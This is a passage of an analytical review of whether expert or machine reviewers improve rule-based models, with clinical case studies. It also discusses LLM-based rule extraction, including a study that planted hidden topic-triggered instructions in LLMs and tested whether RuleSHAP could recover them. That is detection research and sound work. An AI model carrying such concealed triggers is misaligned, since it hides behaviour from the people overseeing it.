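| Rule set | F1 on the hospital's own test patients |
|---|---|
| 3,198 rules from the forest | 0.48 |
| 389 rules after the lasso | 0.52 |
| 180 rules after expert review | 0.56 |

The final system reached an F1 of 0.53 on 4,177 patients from the Boston hospital whose records Gennatas and colleagues also used. The random forest reached 0.46 with its standard alarm threshold and 0.48 with a threshold chosen to maximise F1.

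These figures look like the best evidence for expert filtering, but "expert review" covers several steps:

1. Three experts scored each rule from 1 (implausible) to 3 (plausible). The researchers then excluded rules that had an average score of 1 and were also in the bottom third for accuracy.
2. A panel of 15 experts looked at the patients for whom each remaining rule had raised an alarm, including their vital signs over the previous three hours. The panel changed conditions and added new ones by majority vote.
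3. A program searched for the best new thresholds for the rewritten rules.

The first step can't account for all 209 rules removed, because its stated criterion could remove at most a third of the 389, or about 130. It would probably remove far fewer, since an average of 1 requires all three experts to give the lowest score. The researchers also say in their methods that they excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rises and falls. This may explain some of the other deletions, but it requires no medical judgement, and they don't report how many rules it removed.

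The rise in F1 from 0.52 to 0.56 therefore reflects the combined effect of deletion, rewriting and new thresholds. A program that adjusted the thresholds of the 389 rules in the same way, without experts, might have raised F1 as much. It is also unclear whether the review helped in Boston, because Wang and colleagues compare the final system there only with the random forest and not with the 389 rules.

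The results also differ from those of the other two studies, where filtered rules lost some accuracy on familiar data and gained some on changed data. In this study, the final rules beat the starting point by 0.08 in Guangzhou and by 0.05 to 0.07 in Boston. If the experts had mainly removed patterns peculiar to the Guangzhou hospital, the advantage should have been larger in Boston. A roughly constant advantage fits better with the idea that rewriting and retuning made the alarms more accurate at both hospitals. The Guangzhou scores are also somewhat too high because the researchers used those test patients to choose the forest's settings, although the experts never saw the patients' data.

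F1 also hides a trade-off between false alarms and late warnings. In Boston, the final system caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, while the forest with its best F1 threshold caught 1,109. The system still had the higher F1 because roughly three quarters of its alarms were right, compared with about half of the forest's, judging by the published scores. But half of the system's correct warnings came 20 minutes or less before the event, compared with 40 minutes for the forest. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether false alarms or late warnings do more harm on a given ward.

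Experts had also helped to define what counted as an event. If a patient's blood pressure or oxygen fell too low and the records showed no treatment, experts decided whether treatment would have been appropriate. Such cases make up about a quarter of the events in Guangzhou and a third of those in Boston. Rules that follow medical opinion have an advantage if medical opinion also helps decide which cases count as events.

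### Why filtering should pay only sometimes

Gennatas and colleagues attribute their result to causal knowledge in the clinicians' answers, which they argue stays true over time while spurious correlations change. Many statisticians have made a similar case for choosing a model's variables by their causal role. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions of this approach. The first keeps only the causes of an outcome. The second keeps a set of variables that together make all the others redundant, and these can include consequences of the outcome, such as the symptoms of a disease.

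The most extensive test of this idea contradicted it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks with data from different groups or settings. For each task, they consulted research and a medical practitioner to choose the variables that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available variable were more accurate than models that used only these causes, on both familiar and new data. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy on new data.

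To predict deaths in the later release of the Boston intensive-care records, the researchers cut 7,491 variables to five, a far more drastic cut than dropping a few disputed rules. The result is closest to what happened when Gennatas and colleagues kept only 53 rules. Gennatas's clinicians also answered a different question, whether a group of patients was at higher risk rather than whether anything in the rule caused deaths, so they would have approved a rule based on a symptom.

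Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the test was not a fair one. In the three tasks they examined, several variables labelled as causes had the least stable relationship with the outcome, and many of the others hardly changed. They show with simulated data when restricting a model to causes does help. The outcome is

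$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the cause, $\mathbf{r}$ stands for the other variables, and $s$ is 1 in the training data. When $s$ was still 1 in the test data, the model with all variables predicted better. When $s$ became −1, so that the other relationships reversed, the model with only the cause predicted better.

The formula also gives the value of $s$ at which the two models predict equally well. Suppose that the noise has variance 1, that the term $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of $x$, and that training data are plentiful. The model with all variables then has an expected squared error of $1 + (1-s)^2 v$, and the model with only the cause has $1 + s^2 v$. The second error is smaller only if $s$ is below one half, so leaving out a non-causal pattern reduces the error only if the pattern loses more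 than half its strength in the new setting.

The site-code rule from the earlier example was clearly worth removing because it lost all of its strength at the second plant. A pattern that weakens by only a third is worth keeping, even if every expert on the panel can see it isn't causal. This may be why the gains in intensive care appeared only when the researchers removed a limited number of rules, and why the gains were so small at the second children's unit, which belongs to the same medical system as the first.

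### The missing comparison with an automatic filter

| Study | Familiar data | Changed data | What changed besides the experts' choice of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | AUC falls | AUC rises unless too few rules remain | The model becomes simpler |
| Children on ventilators | AUC 0.817 to 0.814 | AUC 0.791 to 0.799 | New weights from a different method |
| Early warnings | F1 0.52 to 0.56 | F1 0.53, against 0.46 to 0.48 for the forest | Rewritten conditions and new thresholds |

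The first two studies support a modest claim for expert filtering. Removing the few rules that clinicians dispute most slightly lowers accuracy on familiar data and can slightly raise it when conditions have changed. The students in CoExplain faced a similar trade-off when they edited rules to fit guidelines from other data, but they lost much more accuracy. The third study shows that a long process involving experts can produce a better alarm system, but not which part of the process improved it.

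None of the three studies compared the experts with an equally strict automatic filter. Such a filter would remove the same number of rules from the same list, either at random or by a score such as how much a rule's precision varies from year to year, and the researchers would then refit the weights in the same way. The soft version with $\gamma = 0$ is the closest to this, but it shrinks weights and doesn't remove any rules.

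For the children's study, this comparison would need no new patients or clinicians. A computer could try all 46 ways to drop one rule, or all 15,180 ways to drop three, and rank the clinicians' choice among them. If most of the other choices also raised the AUC at the second unit, the gain would be due to the new weights or the shorter list. If the clinicians' choice beat nearly all of them, that would be the first direct evidence that their judgement carried over to new patients.

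An automatic filter could match the clinicians' AUC and still be less useful. It might well have dropped the rule about low coma scores, but it would not have led anyone to ask the database team how they scored patients with a breathing tube. Gennatas and colleagues estimate that about 1,600 new papers a year cite this family of data sets, and they found that the literature had largely ignored this scoring problem.

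## Can reviewers, human or machine, recognise a wrong rule?

Supporters and sceptics of expert review also disagree about whether reviewers can tell a wrong rule from a sound one. An ordinary review can't settle this, because nobody knows beforehand which rules are wrong. When clinicians disputed rules about deaths in intensive care, Gennatas and colleagues had to investigate whether the clinicians or the rules were wrong. They investigated only the twelve most disputed rules, so they could not count the wrong rules that the clinicians had accepted.

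Planted errors solve this problem. Researchers build a known flaw into a model, or add false rules to a list, and then measure two rates. One is the share $h$ of wrong rules that a reviewer rejects, and the other is the share $f$ of sound rules that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If the same reviewer later rejects a share $d$ of a real list, these rates give an estimate of how much of that list is wrong:

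$$\pi = \frac{d-f}{h-f}$$

In the earlier example with 100 rules, the expert deleted 70% of the spurious rules, 15% of the sound ones and 26% of the whole list. The formula gives (0.26 − 0.15)/(0.70 − 0.15) = 20%, which is the true share of spurious rules. The formula works only if the planted errors are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

In the main experiments with human reviewers, researchers planted flaws in models or explanations and showed the reviewers highlighted images or lists of influential factors. None of the experiments used if-then rules, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing rules.

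### Planted signals in image models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three signals in image data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty, so a network that estimates bone age could learn the tag instead of the bones. To check whether it had, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups. They called a model spurious if the tag changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In a normal model, none of the three signals changed the prediction in this way more than 10% of the time.

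The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that influenced the answer most.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the first two kinds revealed the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. Highlighting also caused false alarms. The researchers compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a tag in dog photographs, four highlighting methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on models that relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 on models that ignored it. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the model used it.

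The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
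|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the spurious model, and that with a warning, only concept activation did. But among people who saw concept activation, the median for the normal model was also one point lower with the warning, so the gap between the two models was the same with and without it. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. The conclusion about the unwarned group may be slightly too negative, because highlighting and concept activation lowered the spurious model's median from 4 to 3.

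*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a score for rating explanation methods. Its results were more hopeful, suggesting that some explanations may reveal a spurious correlation that nobody was looking for. However, the score does not measure how well people interpret those explanations.

### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment with clinicians in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a model's predictions with explanations and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

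Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided accuracy. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. Yet the explanations showed the flaw by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

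This is strong evidence that showing busy professionals a flaw isn't enough. But their task was to diagnose patients, and someone whose only task is to look for faults may be more suspicious. A flaw is also plainer in a written rule, such as "if the patient is over 80, predict pneumonia", than in a highlighted area on an X-ray. Both differences should make flaws easier to catch when reviewing rules, though the experiment didn't measure by how much.

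He and colleagues, who ran the blinded review of insulin explanations, also planted errors in ten cases by shuffling the factors and their contributions to the recommended dose. Clinicians first chose a dose alone, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw it with the faulty explanation, without knowing that it was faulty. The researchers scored the accuracy of the clinicians' doses and their confidence, so the experiment did not directly measure whether they noticed the fault. Before the test, experts had made sure that no shuffled explanation resembled a plausible but rare case. The test therefore included only the errors that should be easiest to notice and left out false rules that sound right, which are the hardest for a reviewer to recognise.

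Other recent studies relied on models' own errors. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, people diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they saw an explanation and 0.056 if they didn't. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. These differences would be expected if explanations helped people recognise wrong predictions, but the standard errors were large.

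Results on whether explanations improve overall accuracy are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with predictions alone, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations raised accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%, a statistically insignificant difference. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether reviewers can recognise a wrong rule, because it can rise when people follow a good model more readily, which would hurt them when the model is wrong.

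### A heart-disease study without planted errors

If experts can recognise wrong explanations, they should disagree most with a model where it predicts worst. Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) report some evidence of this in *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*. Their models predict how six measures of an inherited heart disease will change over ten years. The researchers turned the models' Shapley-based explanations into statements about which factors would raise or lower each measure.

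Thirteen experts with an average of 16 years' experience studied the records of ten patients. They predicted the changes themselves and marked each statement true or false. The errors below are measured in steps on a scale from −3 (largest decrease) to 3 (largest increase).

| Measure | Experts' agreement with the explanations | Model's average error | Individual experts' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
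| Severity of symptoms | 73% | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Width of the left ventricle when full | 52% | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 49% | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Volume of the left atrium | 48% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Width of the left ventricle when contracted | 47% | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Diameter of the left atrium | 36% | 1.70 | 1.69 |

Agreement was lowest for the measure that the model predicted worst and highest for the one it predicted best. Across all six measures, the correlation between agreement and error is −0.82, but without the first and last rows it is slightly positive (0.29).

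There are two more reasons for caution. The experts' predictions were also worst for the diameter of the left atrium, so it may have been hard to predict in these ten patients. And in tests on the full data set, the model for this measure had the lowest error of the six models relative to a simple baseline. Pičulin and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement can mean that an explanation is wrong, that it describes something new, or that the experts found the statements hard to judge. The study had no planted errors, so nobody can tell which of these explains the low agreement.

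### Extracting rules from language models

Most rule extractors need a table of numbers, but a language model takes in and produces text. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, deal with this by extracting rules about concepts. Their method, GloVE, explains language models that act as judges, in this case by labelling requests as harmful or harmless. It works in four steps:

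1. For each request, another language model lists concepts that support each possible label.
2. A standard explanation program, LIME, finds the words that influenced the judge.
3. A language model checks the concepts against these words and drops any that they don't support. What remains becomes a rule for that one request.
4. The software groups similar concepts under a common label, chosen by how many of them imply it, and repeats this until a short list of general rules remains.

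One judge labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. Under the resulting rule, the question is harmful *because* it involves cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context. Anyone who reads the rule can see that the judge was wrong and how to correct its instructions.

The general rules are harder to use. On seven sets of requests, their fidelity was 71% to 98% for one judge and 57% to 97% for another. In a user study, 18 employees of the researchers' organisation predicted a judge's labels for ten requests. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those with rules from an older, word-based method were right 58% of the time. The difference was not significant. On that set of requests, GloVE's fidelity was 74% for one judge and 60% for the other, so even someone who applied the rules perfectly would often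 have been wrong. Still, people who can't use the rules to predict a judge's labels are unlikely to notice when a rule misdescribes the judge.

RuleSHAP, unlike GloVE, was tested on planted behaviour. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, gave five OpenAI and Meta models hidden instructions that applied only to certain topics. Each model had first rated thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or positive they are. It then explained each topic, and software measured features of the explanations, such as length and readability. The extractor had to work out from the ratings and measurements which topics triggered which behaviour.

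RuleSHAP is a version of RuleFit that first uses Shapley values to estimate how important each property is. It favours important properties when it grows trees, and then replaces RuleFit's penalty on the weights with

$$\lambda \sum_k \frac{|a_k|}{\rho_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the average importance of the properties in rule $k$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A rule about important properties therefore survives more easily. RuleSHAP also ranks rules by $|a_k|$ alone, because RuleFit's usual ranking would push down a trigger that affects few topics.

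The table shows how often the top-ranked rule stated the planted trigger exactly:

| Type of trigger | Example | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | Answer in one sentence unless the topic is very common | 40% | 67% |
| Two conditions | Write several paragraphs if the topic is uncommon and at least moderately positive | 32% | 72% |
| Separate ranges | Use convoluted language if the topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for spanning several fields | 27% | 40% |

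Across all triggers, RuleSHAP's top rule was exactly right 57% of the time and RuleFit's 31%. But when Sovrano checked whether the top rules picked out the same topics as the planted triggers, the two methods had almost equal median scores, 0.76 and 0.75 out of 1. So a rule can have the wrong condition and still cover nearly the right cases, and a score based on those cases won't reveal the error.

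These experiments test the extractor and involve no reviewers. RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so even when the right rule was among them, a person would have to search a long list to find it.

A program can also check some rules by intervening in the model. Sovrano and colleagues, who link rules to single internal activations, switched off the activations they had found. In arithmetic, the model then got wrong at least 97.6% of the sums it had previously got right, which confirms that the activations matter. However, across all their tests, only 399 of 1,749 activations had a rule that was good at predicting when switching off the activation would change the result.

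### RuleChef: a language model as the domain expert

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) let a language model review rules. Their system, released in July 2026, also uses a language model to write the rules, which process text and are mostly search patterns. The main test used the rules to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

The system runs the rules on labelled examples, groups the errors, and prompts the language model for a patch. It keeps a patch only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall or precision rises. From time to time, a *critic*, a language model instructed to act as "a human domain expert", also reviews the whole list. It receives each rule's precision and examples of its false alarms, and must explain which rules do the most harm and how to change them. The system handles its comments in the same way as a person's. An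 *auditor*, also a language model, merges or removes rules, and the system reverses any change that lowers F1.

The researchers added these parts one after another and measured F1 separately for items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, and for all others, such as names:

| Version | F1, fixed format | F1, other items | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in one go | 0.74 | 0.07 | 31 |
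| Patches added | 0.63 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Patches must pass the held-out test | 0.84 | 0.44 | 36 |
| Critic and auditor added, three rounds | 0.81 | 0.36 | 21 |
| Critic and auditor, eight rounds | 0.82 | 0.48 | 9 |

The held-out test clearly helped. The critic and auditor lowered both scores after three rounds. After eight rounds with them, the list was much shorter and about as accurate, given that repeated runs varied by about 0.03. No version ran for eight rounds without them, so the extra rounds may explain the later improvement. The critic was never tested without the auditor, so its own contribution is unknown.

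A human reviewer caught an error that did not appear in the held-out data. A rule for quantities matched twice in that data, both times correctly, for a precision of 100%. On the test data it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and F1 for quantities was only 0.06. One sentence of feedback from the researchers raised it to 0.36, and similar comments on two other rules raised F1 by 0.03 and 0.01. The researchers chose the three rules themselves, so this shows that a person's comment can repair a wrong rule, but not how often people would find one.

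The system itself guards against such small samples by ranking rules by the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of their precision. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bound is 34% for a rule that was right in two of two cases and 89% for one that was right in 95 of 100.

### The case for and against machine reviewers

The best argument for machine reviewers is that they can examine every rule. Gennatas and colleagues' clinicians took about 20 seconds per rule. At that pace, one person would need 5 to 13 hours to read one of RuleSHAP's lists. RuleChef wrote and revised its rules for the court decisions in about 12 minutes, with fewer than 20 calls to a language model.

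Machines may also be more consistent than human reviewers. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), experts scored some business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The published percentages would fit a sample of as few as eight scores. Scoring proposals is also more subjective than judging most rules. Language models aren't perfectly consistent either, as the variation between RuleChef's runs shows, and a consistent reviewer can still make the same mistake every time.

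A reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence for a rule when the reviewer shares its errors with the model under review. Two language models trained on similar text may share errors, and their agreement is then no better evidence than agreement between models trained on the same records. The problem is most obvious when a model judges itself. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) turned a decision tree into seven written rules for customer-service replies. Replies that followed the rules succeeded in 29 of 30 conversations, compared with 28 for a basic prompt. But the same language model both wrote and judged the replies, under a different role for each task, and Wang acknowledges that assigning roles does not remove this dependence.

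A machine reviewer may also lack information about how the data arose. A language model would probably flag the asthma rule, but the case has been well known since 2015, so the model may only be repeating its training data. That data can't have covered which hall a site code refers to in a particular company's records.

RuleChef's held-out test would not help with the site-code rule either. Deleting that rule lowers both F1 and precision on the first plant's records, so the system would reject the deletion even if the critic recognised the rule as spurious.

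Giving the machine a written account of what experts know may not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tested a similar approach with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. With information about the expert's background, it predicted 20% to 39% of the scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts, and by 3.2 percentage points on average. When the researchers also added the expert's reasoning on example proposals, the average loss rose to 5.1 points.

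Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. A third possibility is that the small model, or the method of adjusting it, made poor use of the extra text. Advice in words worked poorly in the IDEA experiments too.

The result is a reason not to assume that a language model given an expert's list of criteria can replace that expert. It is less discouraging for facts about how the data arose. An expert can write down "this code refers to the old hall" much more easily than a sense of which business ideas are promising, and a machine reviewer with access to the maintenance log might even find that fact without help.
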